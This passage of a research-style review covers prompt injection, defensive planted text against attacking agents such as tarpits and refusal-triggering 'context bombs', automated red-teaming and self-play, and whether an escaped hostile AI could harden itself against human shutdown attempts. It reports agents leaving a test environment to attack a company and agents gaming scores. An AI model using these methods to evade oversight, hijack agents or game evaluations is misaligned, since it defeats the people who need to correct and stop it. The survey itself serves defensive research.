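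The defence that held was a few lines of ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the secret instructions. It had no recorded leaks in three runs of 500 rounds, and neither did a combination of all the defences that included it. (The preprint counts 15,000 attacks in these tests, although six runs of the stated length would make 30,000.)

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. Deep and colleagues counted a leak only if the reply contained exact text from the instructions, which is also what the filter blocked. They acknowledge that a reply that reworded or encoded a secret would have passed the filter without counting as a leak. The task also suits a filter unusually well, because the defender knows exactly which three strings must stay secret, whereas nobody can list every harmful answer or damaging action. Most of the researchers also work for Swept AI, a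 company that sells security testing and that the preprint recommends.

Their claim that every defence relying on the model eventually broke also needs a qualification, because several weak defences together did much better than any of them alone. When they combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale that gives 0.30 for each secret, so none of the three secrets got out in exact form.

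Deep's team also attacked three models with their makers' normal safety settings and no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst result, a reply that also revealed all three. Each model generated the attacks against itself, so Claude's slower failure may partly reflect a weaker attacker. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were recent models in April 2026, so progress up to then had evidently not removed this weakness.

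A stronger kind of outside check for agents fixes the plan of action before the model reads any untrusted text, so injected instructions can't add a new step. Nasr and colleagues didn't test these designs because the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios. Such agents are less useful, though, because they can't do tasks where the next step depends on what they read. A hostile AI that worked this way would be hard to mislead with planted text, but it would also be bad at reacting to its opponents.

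## Planted text that stops attacking AI agents

Outsiders can hijack a company's AI agents by planting text for them to read, and the company can use the same method against an agent that breaks into its network. The intruding agent has to read the files, passwords and error messages it finds there to decide what to do next, and the defenders control many of them. Tests of this defense are the nearest thing so far to people exploiting the weaknesses of a hostile AI, although the attackers were ordinary models that researchers had told to attack.

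### Diverting or trapping the attacker

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents a defence called Mantis. It sets up decoy services with an obvious weakness, such as a login page that a well-known trick can bypass. Anyone who exploits the weakness is probably an attacker, so Mantis then adds an instruction to the decoy's reply. Formatting codes hide the instruction on a person's screen, but the agent reads the raw text. Instructions that seemed to help the attack, by congratulating the agent and offering a last step, worked better than those telling the agent to ignore its earlier orders.

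Mantis uses the instruction in two ways. In a *counterstrike*, the agent runs a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine. Models might refuse an openly malicious command, but they would download and run a file without checking it. In a *tarpit*, the agent explores an endless fake file system. Mantis creates new folders with tempting names whenever the agent opens one, and Pasquini and his co-authors never saw an agent turn back.

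Mantis both made the attack fail and carried out its sabotage more than 95% of the time against agents running on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Unlike the tarpit, counterstrikes raise legal problems and achieve little if the attacker has isolated the agent's machine.

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes 15 techniques, most of which need no injected instruction. False log entries can lead an agent to give up on a target. Some characters look the same to people but not to models, so a password containing them shows which kind of intruder copied it. The researchers report protecting all 11 of their practice machines without inside knowledge of the attacker. They assume that no person steps in when the agent gets stuck, which is doubtful for a criminal's agent but would fit an AI acting alone.

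### Setting off the attacker's own refusals

Ayzenshteyn's team also noticed that a defender could halt an agent by triggering its model's safety training. In July 2026 Tracebit, a company that sells decoys for detecting intruders, published *Context Bombs*, a test of this method. A context bomb is a short text, hidden in a decoy, on a subject that the attacking model has been trained to refuse.

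Tracebit built an imitation of a company's account on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, with about 300 resources and ten deliberate attack routes. Agents running on five models started with limited access and orders to explore everything and do as much as they could without destroying anything. In some runs, the account contained one decoy secret, an entry that would normally hold a password but instead held a context bomb. The agents did not know about the trick. The table gives the share of runs that reached each outcome, from 152 runs in total.

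| Model | Outcome | Without a context bomb (%) | With a context bomb (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | administrator access | 93 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | any attack route completed | 90 | 0 |
| GLM 5.2 | administrator access | 64 | 6 |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | any attack route completed | 100 | 13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | any attack route completed | 80 | 22 |
| All five | any attack route completed | 91 | 15 |
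| All five | administrator access | 57 | 5 |
| All five | administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36 | 1 |

Text about dangerous biology stopped the two Western models. For the three Chinese models, the most effective texts were in Chinese and about politically sensitive topics. Some of these stops may come from a filter run by the model's provider rather than from the model itself. In Tracebit's illustration, the DeepSeek agent halts on an error message from its provider. An attacker who ran the same model on private hardware would avoid that filter.

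Tracebit mostly avoided planting texts about hacking, because an agent that had got far enough to read one was clearly willing to hack. Anthropic had given Tracebit an exception that let it use Opus for simulated attacks, but Opus still stopped when it read about biology, so the exception had left its other refusals in place. A hostile AI developed from such a model might also keep refusals unrelated to its aims.

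Most texts that made a model refuse in a short exchange failed once an agent had read tens of thousands of tokens. Tracebit tried many candidates on agents in a small simulation and kept the few that still worked. These were therefore adaptive attacks, tuned on models that the company could run as often as it liked. People facing an AI they couldn't test texts on would have to rely on texts found on other models, which might not work on it.

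The figures are also uncertain because each model had only about 15 runs in each condition (152 runs across five models and two conditions). A model that never succeeds in 15 runs could still have a true success rate as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. The clean account had no decoys, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the text from that of the decoy. In Tracebit's later tests, 70 of 71 runs reached an objective when the account contained only ordinary decoys, which suggests that the text made the difference. Tracebit has since built context bombs into its product, so it has a commercial interest in these results.

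Tracebit did not test OpenAI's models or *abliterated* models, which have been modified to remove their refusals. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, points out that the method works only on agents with such safeguards, and he expects more attackers to run models without them. A commenter on his post predicted that attackers would notice the stopped runs and filter the text out. A filter that looks for forbidden words might not be enough. In early tests, Tracebit disguised the texts with a simple encoding, and they still worked about 90% of the time because the models decoded them. But attackers could have the filter decode them first.

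### Traps that do not depend on refusals

An AI with no refusal training could still misjudge what it finds. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) tested nine traps that rely on such mistakes, on seven models in 773 runs. It did not count runs that ended in a refusal or a provider's block, so its results are better evidence about an AI without safety training than the July results are.

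Tracebit's simplest trap was a fake security report that described the real targets as decoys. GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs in an account with ordinary decoys, but in only 2 of 40 after Tracebit added the report. Another trap gave the agent layers of encryption to crack. This increased GLM 5.3's average time to reach its first objective from 4 minutes to 31, but it still reached one in all ten runs.

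With all nine traps in place, 13 of 70 runs reached an objective, and 8 of those 13 were among GPT-6 Astra's 10 runs. The traps still lengthened Astra's average run from 9 minutes to 81 and reduced the objectives it completed per run from 2.4 to 1.1.

Tracebit says it has found that more capable models are harder to deceive. But in July, the two most capable attackers were the ones that stopped every time. This is probably because the July texts exploited safety training, while the October traps exploited poor judgement. Better judgement should help a model recognise a false report, but it won't necessarily weaken a trained refusal. If so, a very capable hostile AI would be hard to stop with lies about the network, and a context bomb could stop it only if it still had refusals to trigger.

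Even a trap that only delays an agent can be useful if people act in the meantime. After five minutes, agents had reached an objective in 41 of the 71 runs with ordinary decoys and in none of the 70 runs with all nine traps.

Other defences let the attack continue somewhere harmless. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that uses decoys to identify an attacker and then sends all the attacker's later requests to an isolated copy of the web application. In about half of the runs with this defence, an attacking agent called ARTEX broke into the copy. It never compromised the real application, though it could have done so with a request that arrived before the defence had identified it. In 30 of 120 tasks, ARTEX reported a fake secret as genuine. In five of those cases, the same report correctly called something else a decoy, so suspecting decoys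 was not enough for ARTEX to tell which items were fake.

*Optional Traps* (2026) also avoids hidden instructions, so that the defence won't depend on how a particular model reacts to them. It compares a network with decoys to one that has the same security fixes but no decoys. Without that control, the effect of the fixes could be mistaken for an effect of the decoys. Few earlier studies of AI attackers included such a control.

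### Agents that expect a trap

In an earlier Tracebit study, ten models made 951 attacks on an account with ordinary decoys. *Webinar* (Brucato, 2026) reports that in 95.9% of runs, the decoys raised an alarm before the attack succeeded. Tracebit also warned some agents that they might be facing deception. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that the warned agents were significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes. Although the warning could have helped them avoid the decoys and do more damage, their caution apparently hindered them more than it helped.

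That warning was vague, and specific advice has had the opposite effect. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a hacking agent that had to recognise *honeypots*, which are decoy systems. It identified them correctly 97% of the time when its instructions listed clues to look for and 19% of the time without the list. Publishing a trap therefore makes it easier to defeat, and Tracebit expects future models to be trained on its own research. Its July report does not include agents that knew about context bombs, so it doesn't show how well the method works against them.

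Agents are also getting better at rejecting injected instructions in general, so *Say Shibboleth* avoids them and makes the agent reveal itself in other ways. One fake service releases its passwords only after the agent writes a short record of its proposed change. From such answers, including any model name the agent gave, Pasquini and colleagues picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. This could help a defender choose a context bomb, since different models stop at different topics. But the method compares an agent's writing with samples from known models, so it could not recognise an AI that nobody had sampled.

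*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) suggests how hard prompt injection has become. Its adaptive search succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini Flash 3.6 with the provider's added defences, and an existing attack tool succeeded in 2. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues defeated most of the twelve defences they tested, some of them on the same benchmark. But the 2026 search was allowed only 25 queries, and the paper still concludes that prompt injection "is not solved".

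### Whether the weakness can be removed

Prompt injection may never be solved completely, according to a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who signs himself David C. His December 2025 article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares it with an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection entirely by passing the visitor's text to the database in a form that it never treats as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text it is given, whether that text came from its owner or from a stranger's CV. Training, filters and special markings only try to add this missing separation.

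This is a good argument that nobody can guarantee a model's immunity, but it doesn't rule out that attacks could succeed only very rarely. People also take in orders and information through the same eyes, and few would obey an instruction they found in a stranger's CV. A model might learn to make this mistake just as rarely. The programmer Willison (2025) objects that even rare mistakes are too many for security, because databases would not be safe if the fix for the older attack worked only 99% of the time. But people who plant text to stop a hostile AI need the text to work, so rare mistakes by the AI would not be enough for them.

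The strongest reply to the Centre's argument is to put the protection outside the models, since they will sometimes be fooled. David C himself recommends that ordinary code limit what an AI system can do, whatever text the model has read. The filter that held in Deep and colleagues' tests was code of this kind. Narisetty's (2026) results in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* are also consistent with such code being harder to beat than detection by the model, but Narisetty says they do not establish it.

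A hostile AI could use the same approach to block a counterstrike, since ordinary code can forbid commands that open its machine to outsiders. A context bomb is harder to block because it works without the agent taking any action. Code would have to keep the text from reaching the model, and an agent that explores an unfamiliar network can't avoid reading what it finds. The agent also can't use a rule about permitted actions to determine whether a security report is genuine.

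### Attacks that no human ordered

In all these experiments, researchers told the agents to attack and scored them on a fixed list of objectives. An AI acting for itself could choose other targets, wait for months or leave a network that looked suspicious, and none of the tests measured how planted text would affect such an AI.

The closest real case is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside a test environment attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) describes how agents came across an unsanctioned message board and joined the attack. OpenAI has since recommended decoys to slow such agents down. Cox (2026), in *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach*, says Tracebit cannot tell whether context bombs would have worked, because it does not know which models were involved or what software coordinated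 them.

Planted text could be more or less effective against many agents than against one. Copies of the same model refuse the same things, so a text that stops one copy will probably stop others that read it. But agents that share a message board could warn each other which files not to read.

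## AI systems that search for and repair weaknesses automatically

Agents can warn each other about a trap only after one of them has found it. An AI that attacked itself could find some of its weaknesses before its opponents did, then train itself to resist those attacks. Developers already use AI systems to do both, and the results are the most direct evidence on whether an AI could harden itself.

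### Breaking published defences

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people had to design adaptive attacks by hand. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this instead. An agent receives the code of an image defence, 1,000 pictures and a limit on how much it may change them. It must return altered pictures that the defended network misclassifies. The attack counts as successful if the network's accuracy falls below half of its accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

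The benchmark contains 51 defences in ordinary research code and 24 that were rewritten for a Google course to make them easy to study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 teaching versions but only six or nine of the other 51 (the paper gives both figures). Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the research code, breaking 11 defences, but broke only 13 of the teaching versions.

The team split the task into four stages: running the defence, getting a usable gradient from it, attacking with a single step, and attacking with many steps. On the research code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first stage for 31 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. So 29 of its 40 failures came before the attack stages. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a programming library. The models spent most of their time on these defences calling functions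 that the old version didn't contain. The low scores therefore reflect trouble with messy software at least as much as a lack of ideas for attacks. Some of the later failures were due to masked gradients, which had also misled many human testers.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and there seem to be no published scores for newer agents. *Claudini* (2026), a study of agents that write attack programs, still cites the 2025 results.

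### New attack programs

The agents in *Claudini* produced programs that outperformed more than 30 published ones. The best new program succeeded on 80% of 40 test requests against an OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content, compared with 48% for the best published one. The new programs succeeded in all 50 tests against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, the model retrained to resist prompt injection, while the best earlier program succeeded in 82%. The agents had developed these programs on unrelated models and for a different task. These tests only required MetaSecAlign to print one particular word, a much narrower goal than making an agent take a harmful action.

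Most of the progress came from recombining published techniques and adjusting their settings. The agents did much worse without the collection of earlier attacks, and the two best agents, which ran on different companies' models, arrived at the same idea independently. An AI that searched for its own weaknesses this way would probably start with those that known techniques can reach. That would still be useful to it, since known ideas were enough for Nasr's team to defeat twelve defences. *Claudini* treats its result as a lower bound on what research agents can do, partly because its setup made it hard for them to explore half-formed ideas.

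### Training an attacker and a defender together

A list of successful attacks makes a system safer only once somebody trains on it. *Self-play* combines finding attacks with training on them, because one model attacks, another defends, and both learn from the outcome. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had the same language model play both roles. As the attacker, it rewrites a request to disguise its purpose. As the defender, it answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate judge model decides who won. Half of the original requests are harmless, and the defender loses if it refuses those, so it can't win by refusing everything.

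The basic game is

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(y_A,y_D)\right]$$

Here $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$ are the strategies of the attacker and the defender, $y_A$ is the attack, $y_D$ is the reply, and $r$ is the judge's score, which is negative for an unsafe reply. Liu and colleagues proved that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The defender could score zero by always refusing, so at equilibrium it must average at least zero against the attacker. If some prompt gave a negative score, the attacker could gain by switching to that prompt, which an equilibrium rules out.

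The theorem applies to every prompt, including attacks that nobody has thought of. But it holds only if training reaches the equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues concede is difficult in practice, and "safely" means only that the judge approves. Idealised self-play in Go has a similar guarantee, yet KataGo, which was trained through self-play, still lost to the ring attack.

The team then attacked the trained models with three published methods not used in training. X-Teaming plans a conversation over several turns, PAIR revises a request in response to the model's replies, and AutoDAN searches automatically for effective wordings. The table gives attack success rates before and after self-play for three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model.

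| Model | X-Teaming, before → after (%) | PAIR, before → after (%) | AutoDAN, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 88 → 62 | 29.7 → 14.8 | 51.8 → 45.2 |
| 7 billion parameters | 88 → 80 | 30.5 → 18.5 | 55.5 → 33.6 |
| 14 billion parameters | 76 → 66 | 21.8 → 10.8 | 17.0 → 10.5 |

Every attack success rate fell, so the training carried over to attacks that weren't used in it. X-Teaming still succeeded most of the time, perhaps because each training game consisted of only one message and one reply. All three attacks were already public, and the defence's developers ran the tests themselves.

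A changing attacker was also better training than a fixed list. On a collection of disguised harmful requests, attacks on the largest model succeeded 74% of the time before training, 51% after training on fixed attacks and 37% after self-play. (The requests that the attacker rewrote during training came from the same collection, so this test was closer to the training than the other three.)

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used separate attacker and defender models. They gave the attacker no examples of jailbreaks, so it had to discover disguises by trial and error. They trained the defender on the disguises that worked, then tested it against five published attack families. Its harm score, which is zero for a refusal and otherwise rises with how specific and convincing the harmful answer is, fell by an average of 43.2%. An otherwise identical defender trained on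 one fixed attack family did not generalize in this way.

The gains were uneven. The harm score under PAIR fell by only 20% to 28%. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu worked slightly better than before on one of the two test sets, and a set of hand-written jailbreaks still succeeded 27.8% of the time. The defender's score on a test of general conversation fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. Markasserithodi and colleagues think the defender learned to recognise elements that different attacks share, such as invented stories and roles. The translation result fits this explanation because a translated request contains none of those elements, but the hand-written jailbreaks fit it less well because they also rely on role-play.

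### Why the search stays narrow

Self-play gives an attacker no incentive to vary its attacks if one tactic keeps working. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that didn't learn, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic, out of 35 that the team distinguished. Self-play raised the effective number of tactics only from 1.9 to 4.6.

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, describe two problems that make each other worse. The attacker settles on a few strategies, and the defender, which sees only those, forgets how to resist earlier ones. To measure the first problem, they sort attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack, which has 120 cells, and calculate

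$$\frac{H(p)}{\log 120}$$

where $p$ is the share of attacks in each cell and $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The ratio is 1 if the attacks cover all the cells evenly, and about 0.29 if they are divided equally among only four.

Yu and colleagues' method gives the attacker an extra reward for attacks in neglected cells. It also keeps old attacks and estimates how likely each is to work now, so the defender can practise on those that may still be dangerous. They report that this improved resistance to attacks not used in training. But people wrote the list of ten styles in advance, so an attack in an eleventh style would earn no extra reward for being new.

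An attacker can still go beyond its examples by combining them. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that its attacker developed combinations it had not seen. The agents in *Claudini* similarly combined published attack programs.

### OpenAI's automated red team

A *red team* attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using an AI red team to find and patch weaknesses in the company's browser agent. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports on a stronger attacking model, trained on the scale of some of the company's largest training runs of this type. GPT-Red played against varied defending models, and in each scenario it could control something specific, such as part of a file or the text of an email. After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate prompt injections for training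 GPT-5.6.

GPT-Red is a strong attacker even in scenarios it did not train on. It succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human testers. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

An early version of GPT-Red found a type of prompt injection that OpenAI describes as new. Its success rate reached at least 95% against GPT-5.1 but was below 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If the type really was new, this is the clearest case so far of an AI finding an attack technique and its developer fixing the weakness before outsiders were known to have exploited it.

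GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The test used environments held out of training, but the attacks came from the same attacker that produced the training data. KataGo also usually beat the attacker it had just trained against, but lost once that attacker trained further. OpenAI gives no figure for a version of GPT-Red trained further against GPT-5.6, which would be a much harder test.

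The company keeps GPT-Red internal and reports no attempt by outsiders to break the result, although it says it also uses human and third-party red teams. Outsiders might try false information instead of planted instructions, as Tracebit did when it misled GPT-5.6 Cyber with a fake security report. GPT-5.6 Cyber may not have had the same training as GPT-5.6 Sol, but a model that resists planted instructions could still be misled by false information.

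### Agents that choose the repair

In self-play, people choose the training method in advance. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI agents choose it. The team picked ten failures, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception and *sycophancy* (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each trial took about half an hour on one chip. The agents could see each other's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

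For each benchmark, the team measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

$$\text{share closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.9 would have closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark scored zero overall.

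The agents reduced all ten failures without a significant loss on three tests of general ability. The best methods closed 79% of the gap for prompt injection, 67% for jailbreaks and 26% for sycophancy. For each failure, the repaired models also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. They did better on almost every failure in conversations of up to five turns with an AI auditor, which had not guided the search either. However, no people tried to break the repaired models.

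The improvement did not generalize when the agents worked on only one benchmark. The jailbreak benchmarks covered three ways of disguising a request, and a method had to work on all of them. As with image networks, the training had to include several kinds of attack.

After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and each agent score was the best of roughly 150.

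In an experiment closer to an AI repairing itself, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best attempt had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the AI auditor that measured this had also guided the search, so this result is weaker evidence than the tests on unseen benchmarks.

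### Failures without a name

Somebody had named each of the ten failures and built a way to measure it before the agents started. The same is true of the failures that an earlier agent repaired in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), such as political bias and one type of jailbreak. Resisting an attack that nobody has named is a different task. Chen and colleagues say that their agents have nothing to optimise without a benchmark. They suggest training a model to predict the next generation of models' new failures from those of earlier generations, but they have not tested this.

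Self-play falls between the two tasks. The attacker can find a technique nobody has named, as GPT-Red apparently did, but people still decide what counts as a successful attack. If the judge mistakes a harmful reply for a harmless one, the defender earns a reward for it.

The searcher also has blind spots of its own. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated researchers may make more closely correlated errors than human ones, because they share weights, data and training. The argument is about safety research in general, but it also applies to a model that attacks itself, which may overlook the same weaknesses when attacking that it misjudges when defending.

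The agents also sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method because it might score higher by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. In *Claudini*, an agent that had run out of real improvements began to exploit the scoring rules, and its later scores did not hold up on new tests. An AI that relied on such agents to harden it could therefore score higher without improving its defences.

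### The same tools in human hands

Any loop that trains a defender also produces an attacker that people can use against other systems. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their attacks against less secure models. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal for this reason. *Claudini* includes a public release of all its attack programs and describes the potential for serious misuse as limited, because the programs work only with access to the target's weights.

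The same restriction would apply to people who wanted to use these programs against a hostile AI. If they had a copy of its weights, they could search for attacks without the AI noticing. Otherwise, the vending machine is the more relevant example, because GPT-Red succeeded there by practising on a simulation first. That simulation closely matched the real agent, and GPT-Red could see how the simulated agent responded to each attack. People might not be able to build as close a simulation of an AI that had retrained itself in secret.

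## Whether a hostile AI could harden itself after deployment

A hostile AI that escaped its developers' control could attack itself and train on the results, as developers already do with their own models. People would look for attacks it had missed. Nobody has run this contest with an AI that really resists being stopped, so any forecast relies on experiments with other systems and on arguments about what such an AI would do.

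### The argument for a lasting human advantage

An optimist could argue as follows:

1. Hardening protects an AI mainly against attacks that it has met or imagined.
2. People will invent attacks that it has neither met nor imagined.
3. The AI cannot repair a weakness until it has seen an attack that exploits it.
4. A successful attack would give people something useful, such as a halt in the AI's activity.
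5. People will therefore keep a means of stopping the AI.

The evidence supports the first premise if the word "mainly" stays in it. KataGo lost to new ring attacks after nine rounds of repair, but other systems often gained some protection against attacks missing from their training. The premise also helps people less as the AI gets better at imagining attacks, and OpenAI's GPT-Red has apparently already found a new type of prompt injection. An AI that resisted only the attacks it had imagined could still be safe from people in practice if it had imagined nearly everything they could come up with.

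Greater intelligence may not be enough to make a hostile AI robust. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023), which draws on the team's attack on KataGo, argues that capability often improves robustness but doesn't guarantee it. Humans, for example, evolved among others who tried to deceive them, yet some cult members have given up their possessions, their liberty and even their lives. People may also have undiscovered weaknesses like those of neural networks, since experiments on people are expensive and nobody can read a brain's wiring. An AI that kept its weights secret would have some of the same protection.

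### Inventing attacks on a more capable opponent

In 2023, FAR.AI knew of no machine-learning system performing a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. FAR.AI considers it natural to expect the balance between attack and defence to stay about the same, since progress in machine learning tends to help both. In that case, systems built in 2040 would resist attacks from 2020 but might fail against attacks invented in between.

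That expectation assumes that the attackers improve too. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, using jailbreaks that imitate human testers. More capable models were better attackers, and attacks succeeded far less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. The paper suggests that human testers, whose abilities stay roughly fixed, may become ineffective against future models.

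This is the best evidence against the second premise, but it may apply only to some attacks. The attackers wrote persuasive prompts, and their success correlated with high scores on social science questions. An attack found by a long search doesn't need an attacker cleverer than its target. Wang's Go program beats KataGo even though it loses to amateurs, and FAR.AI points out that many programs for generating attacks are much simpler than the networks they defeat. People could also use their own AI attackers, so human ability doesn't strictly limit the attacks they can make.

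Defenders have won this kind of contest before, in cryptography. For decades, codebreakers defeated most new ciphers. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were too short. But its successor, adopted in 2001, still appears secure in practice after years of scrutiny. FAR.AI thinks robustness could follow the same course if there are solutions that are hard to find but nearly impossible to break once found. However, a cipher has a much narrower job than an AI acting in the world. A program that nobody can beat at noughts and crosses is easy to write, but FAR.AI expects even limited guarantees to be much harder in open-ended settings.

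In 2023, the researchers estimated when robustness would be solved relative to the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. They gave a 20% chance that it would be solved before then, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. They expected much more money and automated research to go into the problem once such AI existed. These estimates are subjective, but they show that people who had beaten a superhuman system themselves thought the weakness would probably not last.

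The estimates also use a lenient definition of "solved", which requires only that nobody can in practice exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. Attackers could still always trick an AI into giving them 10% more in a trade. They could also divert most of its resources for a while, provided this does no permanent harm and they eventually run out of such tricks. A hostile AI might need to be more robust than that, because a temporary diversion could give people time to shut it down.

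### Weaknesses that intelligence does not remove

People would have a more lasting advantage if some weaknesses could persist however capable an AI became. In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper (2020, revised 2023) hypothesizes that even a superintelligent system could have such a weakness, which he calls an *Achilles Heel*. He defines it as a mistaken way of making decisions that designers can introduce, that stays in the system over time, and that causes failures in unusual situations but hardly affects performance in ordinary ones.

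One of his examples is a game against a predictor that has read the AI's source code. Before each round, the predictor puts a loss of $1 in the box it expects the AI to choose and a gain of $3 in the other. Suppose the AI follows *causal decision theory*, which judges a choice only by what it would cause. It then treats the contents of the boxes as fixed. If it gives a probability $p$ to box A holding the $3, the expected gains in dollars from boxes A and B are

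$$3p-(1-p)=4p-1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 3(1-p)-p=3-4p$$

The two boxes' apparent values always add up to $2, so at least one box looks worth $1 or more. The AI takes the better-looking box and loses $1 whenever the predictor is right. It can repeat this forever, because each new round looks profitable.

This would be hard to use against a hostile AI. People would need to predict its choices, which probably requires a copy of it, and the AI would have to accept the rules. Casper concedes that a sufficiently powerful agent might simply take the money. He adds that people could often get the same behaviour by offering a real reward instead of a bad bet.

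Another of his candidates would be more useful. An AI might believe that it is in a simulation and that the people running the simulation will switch it off if it misbehaves. It would then act as though it had an off-switch that it couldn't block. But the belief could fade if nobody ever intervened, and an AI that suspected people had planted the belief could discard it.

Casper also describes how an AI might overcome such a weakness, either by learning about it, perhaps from his paper, or by building a successor without it. An AI that follows causal decision theory can recognise in advance that it will do badly in certain games, and would choose to rewrite itself before playing them. Most Achilles Heels are therefore unstable by default once a system can create successors, which greatly weakens the case for relying on them against an AI that retrains itself. The hypothesis is also only that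 advanced systems *can* have such weaknesses, so a particular hostile AI might have none.

An informal test, *GPT-4 is easily controlled/exploited with tricky decision theoretic dilemmas*, found that GPT-4 fell for almost all of the paper's dilemmas, though some took several tries. It avoided those based on a theorem of logic only because it reasoned too poorly to follow them. One commenter objected that the test recorded what GPT-4 said, which might differ from what it would do. Another replied that there would be no difference if the same text controlled a robot. GPT-4, a 2023 model, could not redesign itself, so the test doesn't show whether the weaknesses would survive in a system that could.

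A commenter on *Pitfalls for AI Systems via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper's post about the paper, suggested keeping a secret stock of philosophical problems that would trap an AI in endless computation. He gave this last line of defence about a 0.1% chance of working. Another replied that an AI with this weakness would probably trap itself without help, and that the problems would hardly slow down the more worrying kind of AI.

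Developers might do better to plant a weakness before they release a system. In the discussion of FAR.AI's analysis, one reader suggested making AI systems robust to most attacks but leaving a few secret exceptions. A reply added that developers might use cryptography to make the exceptions almost impossible to find without knowing how they were built. In principle, this gets around the third premise, because the AI could search for the weakness and still miss it. Retraining might not remove it, since some of the runs by Casper's later team entrenched hidden triggers. But a successor trained from scratch wouldn't inherit the weakness, and anyone who stole the secret could use it against a well-behaved AI.

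### Whether full protection would be worth the cost

An AI that could remove more of its weaknesses might decide to spend the effort elsewhere. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines a common argument that advanced AI will not be exploitable, because developers and competition will push it to become competent and being exploitable makes a system less competent. He uses "exploitable" in a narrow sense, to mean that the AI's preferences would lead it to accept a series of trades that guarantees it a loss.

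He thinks the drawbacks of complete immunity probably outweigh the benefits. Successful organisations already tolerate this flaw. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If the three form a board that decides by majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so someone could charge it a fee for every switch. Many companies still use majority votes, presumably because such fees are rare or voting has other advantages.

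An AI could put the effort needed to make its preferences perfectly consistent into something else, such as understanding financial markets better. Full consistency may also take too much computation. The benefit is small if nobody is trying to exploit the inconsistencies, and an opponent who is trying can use lies or force instead.

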